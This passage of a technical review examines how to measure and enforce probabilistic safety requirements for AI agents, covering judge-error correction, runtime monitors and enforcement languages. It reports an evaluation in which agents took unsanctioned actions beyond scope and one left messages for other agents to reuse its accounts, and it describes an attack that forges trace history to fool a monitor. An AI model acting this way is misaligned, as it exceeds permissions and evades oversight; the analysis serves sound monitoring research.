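Neither rate is a share of steps, because calculating that would require the total number of actions. If each run had 100 actions, for example, 19 of 12,200 actions would be unsanctioned, and the agents would meet a requirement that 99.8% of steps be safe. But only 91.8% of runs were free of unsanctioned actions. The interval for that figure is 85.4% to 96.0%, so 122 runs are too few to tell whether the agents would meet a requirement that 95% of episodes be safe.

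The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show because the runs were not independent. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its scope. AISI therefore warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 8.2% applies to this test and is not an estimate of the same models' failure rate in ordinary use.

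### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026), the predecessor of the contracts paper described in the first section, combines a probabilistic specification with a software library that monitors agents. A contract contains preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts, and two kinds of rules for states and actions. *Hard constraints* must hold at every step. For instance, an agent that gives financial advice must never reveal personal data or make an unauthorised trade. The agent may briefly break *soft constraints*, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers in time. A contract can also specify recovery actions, such as prompting the model to correct its answer.

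Let H(t) and S(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold at step t. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* a contract over a session of fixed length if, given the preconditions, both of these formulas hold:

- P≥p[G(H = 1)]
- P≥p[G(S < 1 − δ → F≤k (S ≥ 1 − δ))]

F≤k means "within k steps". Bhardwaj presents both as PCTL formulas, though the second has one temporal operator inside another and so belongs to PCTL*.

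The parameter p is a share of sessions, δ is a share of constraints and k is a number of steps. With δ = 0.1, an agent can break one of ten soft constraints throughout every session. With k = 3, it can fall below the tolerance for three steps, recover for one and repeat. It would then satisfy the soft formula with probability 1 while complying in only a quarter of its steps. The definition limits how long a lapse lasts, but not how often lapses occur.

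Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that has a 99% chance of complying at each step. Over 100 steps, it has a 36.6% chance of no violations. If it recovers from 95% of violations, it has at least a 95% chance of recovering from all of them. The second figure is higher partly because it refers to a weaker requirement, which allows violations if the agent recovers from them, and the chance of no violations is still 36.6%.

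#### The drift bound

The paper's main theorem concerns *drift*, a score for how far an agent's behaviour has moved from its contract. The score combines the share of broken constraints with a measure of how much the agent's mix of actions differs from a reference mix. The theorem assumes that drift D follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is a constant push away from the contract, γ is the strength of recovery, which pulls the agent back in proportion to its current drift, and σ dW is random noise. In the long run, D has mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ), and it exceeds α/γ + η with probability at most exp(−γη²/σ²). For example, with α = 0.02, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, mean drift is 0.1, and drift exceeds 0.2 less than 1% of the time.

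The mathematics is standard, but the equation assumes that enforcement pulls a drifting agent back, which is what one would most like to prove. It also assumes that α, γ and σ remain constant and that the process has had time to settle, which Bhardwaj acknowledges may not be true of short sessions. The equation doesn't describe an agent that abruptly switches to a harmful plan. An agent with low drift can also be unsafe, since a single unauthorised trade hardly changes its mix of actions.

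#### Does detecting more violations show a benefit?

Bhardwaj's evaluation used 1,980 sessions with models from six vendors, all acting as a financial adviser. The main experiment tested seven models in a total of 420 six-turn sessions, half with a contract and half without. With a contract, the system prompt listed the rules, and a soft violation led to one request for a corrected answer. Without one, the model received only a description of the domain. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models, judged each turn against 12 constraints.

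The main result is that agents with contracts "detect" 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts miss. This alone doesn't show a benefit, because an agent without a monitor reports no violations by definition. Even a monitor that raised false alarms at random would report more. A fair test has to measure both groups in the same way and compare how often they actually break the rules.

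Bhardwaj replayed the sessions that had run without contracts through the same evaluator, which found between 0 and 0.3 soft violations per session. Taken at face value, this means that agents with contracts broke far more soft constraints than agents without them. Bhardwaj compares the contract to a new test suite that reveals existing bugs, but a new test suite would also find those bugs in the old code.

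I doubt that contracts made the agents so much worse. For GPT-5.2, the reported mean and effect size are consistent with 28 sessions with six violations each and two with seven. That is almost exactly one violation per turn. This pattern looks more like one constraint failing automatically whenever a contract was active than like a language model's mistakes, which would vary more. A breakdown of violations by constraint would show whether that happened.

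Another experiment removed parts of the contract. Removing recovery left the mean number of soft violations unchanged for all four models tested (for example, 6.67 for Claude Opus 4.6). An overall reliability index fell by about 0.2, but recovery is one of its components. If the monitor counted violations before any correction, recovery may still have improved the final answers without changing these counts.

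Average drift was also identical to three decimal places with and without recovery, although according to the theorem weaker recovery should increase it. The exact match is also surprising because Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent. The experiment on longer sessions doesn't fill this gap, because it reports no drift for agents without contracts.

Hard constraints allow a fairer comparison, since the paper reports compliance for both groups. Average compliance was 97.3% with contracts and 96.1% without. The difference was statistically significant for Mistral Large 3 (88.2% against 83.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (94.6% against 91.4%), but not for the other five models. This is modest evidence of a benefit, but the library only logged hard violations and didn't try to correct them, so the improvement may come from just listing the rules in the prompt. A third group with the rules but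 no monitor would separate the effect of the rules from the effect of monitoring.

#### What the sessions say about p

Hard compliance is the average share of hard constraints met, while p is the share of sessions in which no hard constraint fails. The paper doesn't report p, and it can't be calculated from the average. With a contract, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93 hard violations per session, or about 58 in 30 sessions. The figures imply six hard constraints, and so 36 checks per session. All 58 violations could fall in two sessions, leaving 93% of sessions with none, or every session could have at least one.

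Three models had no hard violations in their 30 sessions with a contract. This supports a p of at least 90.5% with 95% confidence, well below the 99% that Bhardwaj suggests for safety-critical uses. The 30 sessions were ten tasks run three times each, so if the repetitions add no information, the lower bound falls to 74%.

For certification, Bhardwaj proposes an SPRT that compares a p of 90% with a p of 95%, and estimates that a good agent would need 150 to 300 sessions. Bhardwaj describes this as 60 to 120 times fewer than a fixed sample of about 18,445, but that sample size is for a harder task, estimating p to within one percentage point. A fixed test that distinguishes 90% from 95% with the same error rates needs about 290 sessions, so the real reduction is roughly half. Passing the SPRT shows only that p is above 90%, and an agent with a p of 93% would pass more than half the time.

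## What if the monitor mislabels steps?

A monitor can report the wrong share of safe steps even if it counts correctly, because a separate component decides which steps are safe. That component may be a rule about tool names, a trained classifier or a language model acting as a judge, and all of these make mistakes. When violations are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If people label a sample of steps by hand to estimate how often the component errs, simple algebra can correct the average share, but not the verdict on a single episode.

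### From the true share to the reported share

Let u be the true share of unsafe steps. The *detection rate* d is the probability that the labeller flags an unsafe step, and the *false alarm rate* f is the probability that it flags a safe one. Flagged unsafe steps then make up d·u of all steps, and flagged safe steps make up f·(1 − u). The expected reported share r is the sum:

r = d·u + f·(1 − u) = f + (d − f)·u.

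For realistic error rates, take the judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 model that decided whether pairs drawn from different reviewers of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94, so d is 87.1% and f is 3.2%. A judge of agent steps with the same error rates would report these shares on average:

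| True share of safe steps | Reported share of safe steps |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.8% |
| 99% | 96.0% |
| 98% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 63.2% |

Even a perfectly safe agent would normally fail a 97% requirement under this judge. The error changes direction at u = f/(1 − d + f), here about 20% unsafe steps, where missed violations and false alarms cancel out. Agents with a lower rate of unsafe steps look less safe than they are, and agents with a higher rate look safer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this turning point for any pair of error rates.

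### Correcting the share

Solving the equation for u gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

u = (r − f)/(d − f).

With the judge above, a reported unsafe-step rate of 4.87% becomes (4.87 − 3.19)/(87.14 − 3.19), or 2.0%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes d is greater than f. If they are equal, the labeller flags safe and unsafe steps equally often, so its output gives no information about u. If they are close, dividing by their difference magnifies small errors, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can widen sharply.

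In practice d and f are themselves estimates from hand-labelled steps, known as a *calibration set*. Suppose the judge labels n steps, and the calibration set has m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe steps. In this notation, the variance that Lee and colleagues give for the corrected share is approximately

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − u)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + u²·d(1 − d)/m₁ ] / (d − f)².

The first term shrinks as the judge labels more steps, which takes little effort. The other two shrink only with more hand labels. If u is small, the last term hardly matters, so most of the hand labelling should go to safe steps, to estimate the false alarm rate more precisely. In our 2% example, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives roughly ten safe steps for every unsafe one. The unsafe steps shouldn't be found by searching among flagged steps, because that would make the detection rate look too high.

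Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 hand-labelled ones. Intervals computed without correcting for the judge's errors almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. On real comparisons between chatbots, however, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish an agent that meets the requirement in 95% of steps from one that meets it in 99%.

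#### When hand labels alone do better

Correcting for a judge's errors may take more hand-labelling than not using a judge at all. To estimate an unsafe share of 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point, a tester using the judge above needs about 1,700 hand-labelled safe steps, even if the judge then labels an unlimited number of further steps. A tester who labels a random sample by hand, without a judge, needs about 800 steps.

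Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge does better. If it is equally accurate on safe and unsafe steps, and 2% of steps are unsafe, it must be about 98.1% accurate. Its false alarm rate must then be slightly lower than the violation rate it helps to measure. If 50% of steps are unsafe, 85.4% accuracy is enough. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

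Alternatively, *prediction-powered inference* starts with the share of unsafe steps in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much the judge's flagged share differs between that sample and the full log. Tuning the size of the adjustment can reduce the variance. This method is a good choice if the sample is drawn at random from the log, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if testers deliberately build a sample that is half unsafe, the judge flags about 45.2% of it, which is 4.8 points too few. Adding those 4.8 points to the 4.9% that it flags in the log gives an estimate of 9.7%, although the true share is 2%. Rogan and Gladen's formula still gives 2%, because it uses separate error rates for safe and unsafe steps.

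#### Error rates that don't carry over

The formula is correct only if d and f are the same in the calibration set and in the log. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied the correction to 65,704 pairs, including comparisons between two human reviewers, although the calibration set had no human-human pairs. The paper calls the assumption plausible but untested. The assumption is riskier for agents, since a new model or a new kind of task can lead to actions that the judge mislabels more often.

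*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more basic failure in a judge for agents that carry out transactions for real users. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and it reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. If there are no false alarms, the corrected rate is r/d, the reported rate divided by the share of failures the judge detects. If d is 20%, a reported 1% becomes 5%, but a reported 0% stays at 0% whatever d is, so only human labels can show how much the judge missed. If people had found that the judge detects 20% of bad turns, no flags in 1,000 independent turns would still allow a true rate of up to about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

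The 20% also applies to patterns, but correcting a share of turns requires the detection rate per turn. The paper therefore gives only as an illustration its estimate that the true rate is three to six times the reported rate.

### Verdicts on single episodes

The correction works on averages and doesn't identify which steps the labeller got wrong, so it can't change a verdict that depends on which steps those are.

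Suppose the judge with a 3.2% false alarm rate monitors a perfectly safe agent under the prefix reading at 95%. Any flag among the first 19 steps is a permanent violation. If false alarms are independent, at least one occurs in those steps in 46% of episodes, and the monitor wrongly reports a violation in each of them. Under the finished-trace reading, a 20-step episode can contain one false alarm and still pass, and about 13% of episodes fail.

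Mislabelled steps also distort the measured share of good episodes. If an episode is good only when all 20 of its steps are safe, the judge would label only 52% of the perfect agent's episodes as good. To correct that figure, testers need the judge's error rates for whole episodes, which they can measure by labelling episodes by hand.

### Replaying recorded attacks through a monitor

The most detailed test of such errors for agents is the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues. They did not run an agent. They took recorded tool calls from three benchmarks, sorted the tools into risk classes by keywords in their names, and fed the result to MonPoly. Five rules forbid an action unless an approval came earlier in the trace:

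- destroying something, such as deleting or cancelling it;
- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending data to someone else;
- operating a device or changing a configuration.

AgentDojo's labels show which attacks succeeded. STAC consists of 483 attacks in which a series of ordinary-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful last step. R-Judge contains agent records that its creators labelled safe or unsafe.

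| Recorded runs | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack succeeded | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | |
| AgentDojo, attack failed | 938 of 4,749 (19.8%) | |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) | 22.0–37.8% |
| STAC, harmful last step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | 67.7–75.7% |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) | |

The detection rate is low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a leaked secret, which a rule about types of action can't recognise. On AgentDojo, the monitor flagged 52.4% of successful attacks before the final harmful call, which would have left time to intervene, and another 17.7% only at that call.

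The AgentDojo runs in the table are from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, an old model. Across the 22 models with no-defence runs in AgentDojo, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of harmless runs, depending on the model. A current agent might fall for different attacks, so either rate may be different for it.

#### What 29.3% does to a rare violation

Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs are truly unsafe and that the monitor has the AgentDojo error rates. It would flag

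0.701 · 0.02 + 0.293 · 0.98 = 0.301,

or 30.1% of runs. If no run were unsafe, it would flag 29.3%. Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged runs would be unsafe.

The correction recovers the 2% only if the false alarm rate is exactly 29.3%. That rate comes from 123 runs, and its interval is almost eight times as wide as the 2% we want to measure. At the low end of the interval, 22.0%, the corrected share is 17%, and at the high end, 37.8%, it is negative, which in practice means zero. Reducing the standard error of the corrected share to half a percentage point would take nearly 48,000 harmless runs.

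AgentDojo's labels also allow a direct check of the correction. The monitor flagged 34.3% of the runs under attack. Correcting this with the false alarm rate from runs without an attack gives an unsafe share of 12.3%, but the attack succeeded in 28.9% of the runs under attack. Using the lower end of the interval for the false alarm rate, 22.0%, still gives only 25.6%. The formula fails here because the monitor flagged just 19.8% of the runs in which an attack failed, so the false alarm rate from runs without an attack was too high for runs under attack.

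Differences between tasks may explain part of that gap. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, since both the attacks and the legitimate work involve moving money. In the travel tasks, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. An agent that switched from travel to banking would appear far more dangerous even if its conduct had not changed.

#### Missing approvals

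Kekatos and colleagues blame the recordings more than the logic. AgentDojo's runs lack approvals because the user sends one message at the start and gets no later turn to approve a proposed action. A list of keywords would therefore give the same verdicts as the five rules. In STAC, only 3 of 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. None of the three benchmarks records real times, which rules out requirements such as "approved within the last 24 hours".

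τ-bench is a customer service benchmark whose policy tells the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before a change. Approvals are therefore easy to record if the test includes a user who can give them. However, τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate.

More precise rules helped where the recordings held enough information. One rule flags a bank transfer only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule lowered the false-alarm rate on banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0% and the detection rate from 79.2% to 70.0%. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates, d − f, grew from 35 to 46 points, so the more precise rule is better for estimating a share, even though it misses more attacks.

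The keywords also caused errors. The approval keyword "ack", meant to match acknowledgements, also matched the end of "slack", so 595 calls to Slack tools counted as approvals and kept the rules from raising alarms for the rest of those runs. Fixing this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The keywords were entirely right for 47 of 54 tools that people had classified by hand. Under other reasonable classifications, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. MonPoly, its verified version and DejaVu all flagged the same 347 STAC chains, but they used the same labels, so their agreement isn't evidence that the labels were right.

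#### When an attacker writes the history

The reliability of a rule that trusts familiar recipients depends on what information the monitor uses to decide who is familiar. An agent's trace includes text written by outsiders, and an attacker can use that text to make an unknown recipient look familiar. When Kekatos and colleagues simulated this attack, it reversed the verdict on 94.0% of the flagged banking runs and 99.0% of the flagged email runs.

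For a reported share, this is worse than an ordinary loss of accuracy. Detection in the banking runs would fall from 70.0% to about 4%, well below the 24.0% false alarm rate. The correction assumes that the detection rate is higher than the false alarm rate, so it would turn more flags into a lower estimate of unsafe runs.

The fix is to trust a recipient only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent made. With this change, the simulated attack never succeeded, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The fix doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup. The original and fixed rules behave identically on recordings without this attack, so a calibration set drawn from ordinary runs can't show which one a monitor uses.

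Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| What happened | timestamp, actor, tool, action |
| To what or whom | object, recipient |
| Where the information came from | source, trust domain |
| Permission and context | approval identifier, session identifier |
| Effect | state before, state after |

The software that runs a test already has this information when the agent calls a tool, so recording it should be easy. With a reliable approval field, a harmless deletion that the user had approved would no longer count as a false alarm.

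### Errors in the formula

Correct labels don't help if the formula states the wrong requirement. Many projects now use language models to translate English requirements into formulas, and Dantas and colleagues call this translation the field's bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct, and warn that a checker with a wrong formula can approve an unsafe plan.

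Those two figures are the scores of two models in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training, and a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained on the task scored 34.2%. GPT-4o's translations looked much better than they were, since 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable problem.

The task was also quite different from writing a safety formula. The models had to describe planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Most puzzles in the dataset list more than 40 facts, and the whole description had to be equivalent to the correct one. Zuo and colleagues found that many errors came from declaring object types that the puzzle did not use.

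*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) is a closer test. Six newer models translated 15 requirements from real software documents into LTL, five times each. The average share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With only 15 requirements and manual grading, the ranking of the models means little, but the types of error are informative. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, and 23 of the 450 formulas could be true even when the system broke the requirement.

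One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. The models typically wrote that the override is allowed when neither condition holds, which leaves out the prohibition. For an agent, the equivalent mistake is to translate "the agent may send email except during a freeze" as

G(¬freeze → may_send)

instead of G(freeze → ¬send). During a freeze, the first formula is true whatever the agent sends. Inside a percentage, such steps would count as successes and raise the reported share.

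Neither study tested requirements with percentages, so neither the 24.8% figure nor the 17% to 37% error rate for LTL is an estimate of how often a frequency formula would be wrong. Requirements with percentages could be harder to translate, because an English phrase such as "95% safe" doesn't specify the reading or the denominator. They could also be easier, because a specifier can choose the reading, the denominator and the number from a form, and a program can then write the formula.

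The hand labels used to measure the monitor's error rates can also reveal a wrong formula, provided that people label the example episodes according to the English requirement. If they apply the formula instead, they will repeat its mistake, and the monitor will seem to make no errors.

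## Can a required proportion be enforced while the agent runs?

A program can keep an agent above a required share of safe steps by blocking some of its unsafe actions before they take effect. If the share must hold at every moment, the program only has to keep track of the counter D from the monitors described earlier. It must also recognise unsafe actions in advance, and the agent must always have a safe alternative. Ensuring that alternative is probably harder, because the program can block an action but can't finish the task itself.

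### A gate with a budget

The simplest gate works out what D would be after each proposed action:

```
for each proposed action:
    if the labeller flags it as unsafe:
        if D - a >= 0:  D = D - a;  allow it
        else:           block it and ask for another action
    else:
        D = D + (b - a);  allow it
```

At 80%, a safe action adds 1 to D and an unsafe one subtracts 4. In the 20-step example, D is 3 after step 3. The unsafe action at step 4 would lower it to −1, so the gate blocks it. If the agent does something safe instead, D reaches 4 at step 4 and 11 at step 11. The unsafe actions at steps 12 and 13 lower it to 7 and then 3, so the gate allows both. The episode ends with 18 safe steps out of 20.

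D starts at 0 and the gate keeps it from falling below 0, so the completed actions satisfy the prefix reading, though the attempts may not. The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. If the labeller misses unsafe actions that make up 3% of the steps so far, the true safe share can be as low as 77%. False alarms use up the allowance but don't weaken the guarantee. Some actions, such as a database query that returns personal data, can be identified as unsafe only when their result arrives. The gate can then keep the result from the agent, but it can't undo what the tool has done.

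While D is below 4, the gate blocks every unsafe action, so the agent must have a safe action available or be allowed to stop. If waiting counts as a safe step, the agent can wait four times and then do something unsafe. This raises the question of whether the agent should be able to save unused allowance.

Gates for other readings block different steps. A gate that allows at most one unsafe step in each window of five steps would allow steps 4 and 12 and block step 13. If the requirement covers the finished trace and the episode has exactly 20 steps, the agent may take four unsafe steps, so the gate allows all three. If the agent can stop at any time, the gate must either keep D at or above 0 throughout or prevent the agent from finishing while D is negative. A long-run share never requires blocking a particular step, since later steps can always make up for an unsafe one, but a gate that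 enforces the prefix reading also guarantees the long-run share.

### Spending the budget well

The budget gate allows unsafe actions on a first-come, first-served basis. Without planning, an agent can therefore use up its allowance on trivial actions and have none left for one that its task depends on.

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, solve a planning problem of this kind for decisions about people. A classifier recommends accepting or rejecting each applicant in turn, and a *fairness shield* can overturn the recommendation. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group (a or b), the recommendation r and the cost c of overturning it. After T applicants, the acceptance rates of the two groups may differ by at most κ:

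|n_a1/n_a − n_b1/n_b| ≤ κ,

where n_a is the number of applicants from group a and n_a1 is the number of them accepted. This condition is called *demographic parity*. It must hold in every possible run, not just on average. Among all the shields that guarantee it, the best one has the lowest expected total cost.

The algorithm works backwards from the last decision. Let v(τ) be the lowest expected cost still to come after a history τ. When all T decisions have been made, v(τ) is 0 if the condition holds and infinite if it doesn't. Before that,

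v(τ) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(τ, x, follow r), c + v(τ, x, overturn r) },

where the sum covers every possible next applicant x = (group, r, c), and θ(x) is the probability of x. The infinite values rule out any decision that could later make the condition impossible to meet. The number of histories grows exponentially with T, but v depends only on the four counts in the condition, so the algorithm needs one value for each combination of counts. This makes the running time polynomial in T. For 100 decisions, computing the shield took about one second.

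The same recursion can plan when to use a budget of unsafe steps, by tracking the number of steps and the number of unsafe steps. Suppose two steps remain and the agent may take one more unsafe action. At each step it will propose an unsafe action, which is equally likely to be minor, with a penalty of 1 for blocking it, or important, with a penalty of 10. If the gate allows the first action, it must block the second, at an expected penalty of 5.5. If it blocks the first, it can allow the second without penalty. The gate should therefore block the first action if it is minor (1 is less than 5.5) and allow it if it is important (5.5 is less than 10). The expected total penalty is 3.25, compared with 5.5 for the first-come gate. If all blocks carry the same penalty, planning has no advantage here, because a postponed block may never become necessary.

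Cano and colleagues tested their shields on classifiers trained on four public datasets, including credit and criminal justice records. Without a shield, the classifiers violated demographic parity in 44% of cases and *equal opportunity* in 65%. Equal opportunity compares acceptance rates only among applicants who deserved acceptance. With a shield, the classifiers met both conditions at the end of every run.

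The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small in most cases. With κ at 0.1, the loss was less than 9 percentage points for demographic parity, but more than 50 points for equal opportunity in two of the seven test settings. One likely reason is that the shield must decide before it learns whether an applicant deserved acceptance, so it has to allow for both possibilities.

Meeting a fairness condition in each period doesn't guarantee that it holds overall. Suppose the first 50 applicants include one from group a and 49 from group b, and all are rejected. The next 50 include 49 from group a and one from group b, and all are accepted. The two groups' acceptance rates are equal in each period, but over both periods they are 98% for group a and 2% for group b. One of the paper's remedies is to compute a new shield at the start of each period, taking earlier decisions into account. A minimum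 share of safe steps doesn't have this problem. If at least 80% of steps are safe in every episode, at least 80% are safe overall, so a budget gate can reset at the start of each episode.

A shield can always overturn a decision by substituting the opposite one, but a guard that blocks an agent's action has no ready substitute for it. The agent may also behave differently after being blocked. Cano and colleagues assume that θ stays constant and leave the case where it depends on past decisions for future work.

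### Predicting a violation

If θ is wrong, a fairness shield intervenes more than necessary, but its guarantee still holds because the shield checks the real counts. Two systems for agents instead use a learned model to decide when to intervene, so errors in the model can allow violations.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a system that learns a model of an agent's behavior while the agent runs. The developer defines a set of states and actions and adds a call in the agent's code to log each transition. AgentGuard counts the transitions and uses the counts to update a Markov decision process. It periodically runs Storm, a probabilistic model checker, on this model to calculate, for example, how likely the agent is to succeed or how many more cycles it needs. If a result crosses a threshold set by the developer, AgentGuard can raise an alert or call a function that intervenes.

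Koohestani demonstrates this on RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, but reports no safety measurements. He names two limitations. Developers must define the states by hand, and repeatedly checking the whole model can be slow.

Koohestani also proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix a bug, but this can overestimate the agent's chances. In a Markov decision process, the maximum assumes the best possible choice of actions. Suppose one action leads to a fix 90% of the time and another 20%, and the agent chooses the better one a quarter of the time. The maximum is 90%, but this agent's probability of success is only about 38%. For a safety alarm, using the maximum probability of a violation would be cautious, because it assumes the worst choice of actions.

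*ProbGuard* learns its model before deployment and removes the choice of actions, which leaves a Markov chain. It works in four steps:

1. Developers choose true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each possible combination of truth values is a state.
2. A program counts the transitions between states in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities.
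3. While the agent runs, the monitor identifies the current state and computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe one.
4. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor asks the agent to reconsider or halts it.

In the paper's example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", which gives a probability of 16.8%. The program adds a small constant to the count of every possible transition so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero. If the constant is 1 and three transitions are possible, the estimate becomes 32/187, or 17.1%, and a transition that never occurred gets 1/187, or about 0.5%.

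In tests with household agents, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was asked to reconsider. These reductions are relative, so if the unmonitored agent had behaved unsafely in 40% of tasks, a 65.37% reduction would leave about 14%. In driving simulations, the monitor's longest warning came 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and 38.66 seconds before a violation at stricter thresholds.

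ProbGuard usually requires that the agent never reach an unsafe state. This doesn't set a required share of safe steps, but ProbGuard's threshold can enforce a required share of safe episodes. If the learned chain is exact and halting is always safe, a threshold of 99% ensures that at least 99% of episodes are safe. The monitor halts an episode at the start if its probability of staying safe is below 99%, and any later halt can only prevent more failures. This argument doesn't apply when the monitor prompts the agent to reconsider, because the agent's response may not follow the learned chain.

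#### What a learned Markov model misses

A Markov chain's predictions depend only on the current state, not on how the run reached it, so they can underestimate the risk. Suppose that 10% of the runs that reach the state "drafting an email" have read a confidential file, that half of those runs go on to leak it, and that the other 90% never leak anything. The chain assigns every run in this state a 95% probability of staying safe, so a monitor with a 90% threshold never intervenes, even in runs that have read the file, for which the true probability is 50%. Adding the statement "the agent has read a confidential file" would fix this, but the developer has to think of it, and each new statement can double the number of states.

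Rare violations are difficult because a dangerous transition may never occur in the recorded runs. Its estimated probability then depends on the constant that the developer chose. The learned probabilities also go out of date when the agent or its tools change.

A chain could predict whether the agent will meet a required share of steps if each state also recorded how many steps the agent has taken and how many of them were unsafe. A 20-step episode has 231 possible combinations of these two counts, so a chain with 10 states would grow to at most 2,310. If the larger chain's states were labeled unsafe when D is below 0, ProbGuard's method would estimate the probability of satisfying the prefix reading.

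### Can the enforcement languages state a proportion?

Several languages let developers write rules that a program enforces while an agent runs. None of the three compared here has an operator for proportions, though developers could add one as a custom predicate in at least two.

| Language | What a rule can state | Built-in counting |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions on the current event | None |
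| Agent-C | Order of tool calls, with conditions on their inputs, outputs and the tools' state | None |
| ContrAgent | Finite-trace LTL over events, context and counters | Counts compared with constants |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For example, a rule can require the user's confirmation when the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family. A rule can also stop the agent, run a chosen action or prompt the language model to examine its own plan. The conditions can use functions that the developer writes, so one of these functions could maintain D and test whether it would fall below 0.

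Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe execution in over 90% of tests with coding agents, eliminated all hazardous actions in household tests, and kept autonomous vehicles within the law in every driving scenario. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. For example, before the agent opens an order, it must have identified the user by email, and the order must belong to that user. A constraint solver checks each tool call while the language model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate a different one. With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate part of a call, such as one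 argument, but with closed models it must request a new call.

On τ-bench tasks, Kamath and colleagues report that Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed both successfully and in compliance also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The 100% is expected if the solver works, since Agent-C lets through only calls that satisfy its rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative because blocking calls could easily have reduced that share. They also tested AgentSpec with open-weight models, where average compliance was 37.8% without a guard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. This comparison comes from the developers of a system that competes with AgentSpec.

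ContrAgent, the supervisor presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (September 2026), comes closest to stating a proportion. For example, the formula G(Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2) allows at most two transfers in a session. But its numeric conditions can only compare one quantity with a constant, not the number of safe steps with the number of all steps. An absolute budget can replace a proportion only if the episode length is fixed. Otherwise, someone would have to add a condition that computes the proportion outside the formula, as described earlier. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from the trace and reverses any change to the counters, so its counts cover completed actions, as the budget gate requires.

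ContrAgent's main test used SOPBench, a set of customer service tasks with written procedures. The paper reports that correct blocking of forbidden tasks rose from 32% to 98%, while completion of permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. When a second language model judged each call instead, correct blocking also reached 98%, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. A guard's effect on completed tasks therefore depends heavily on how often it blocks harmless actions.

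### The "verifier tax"

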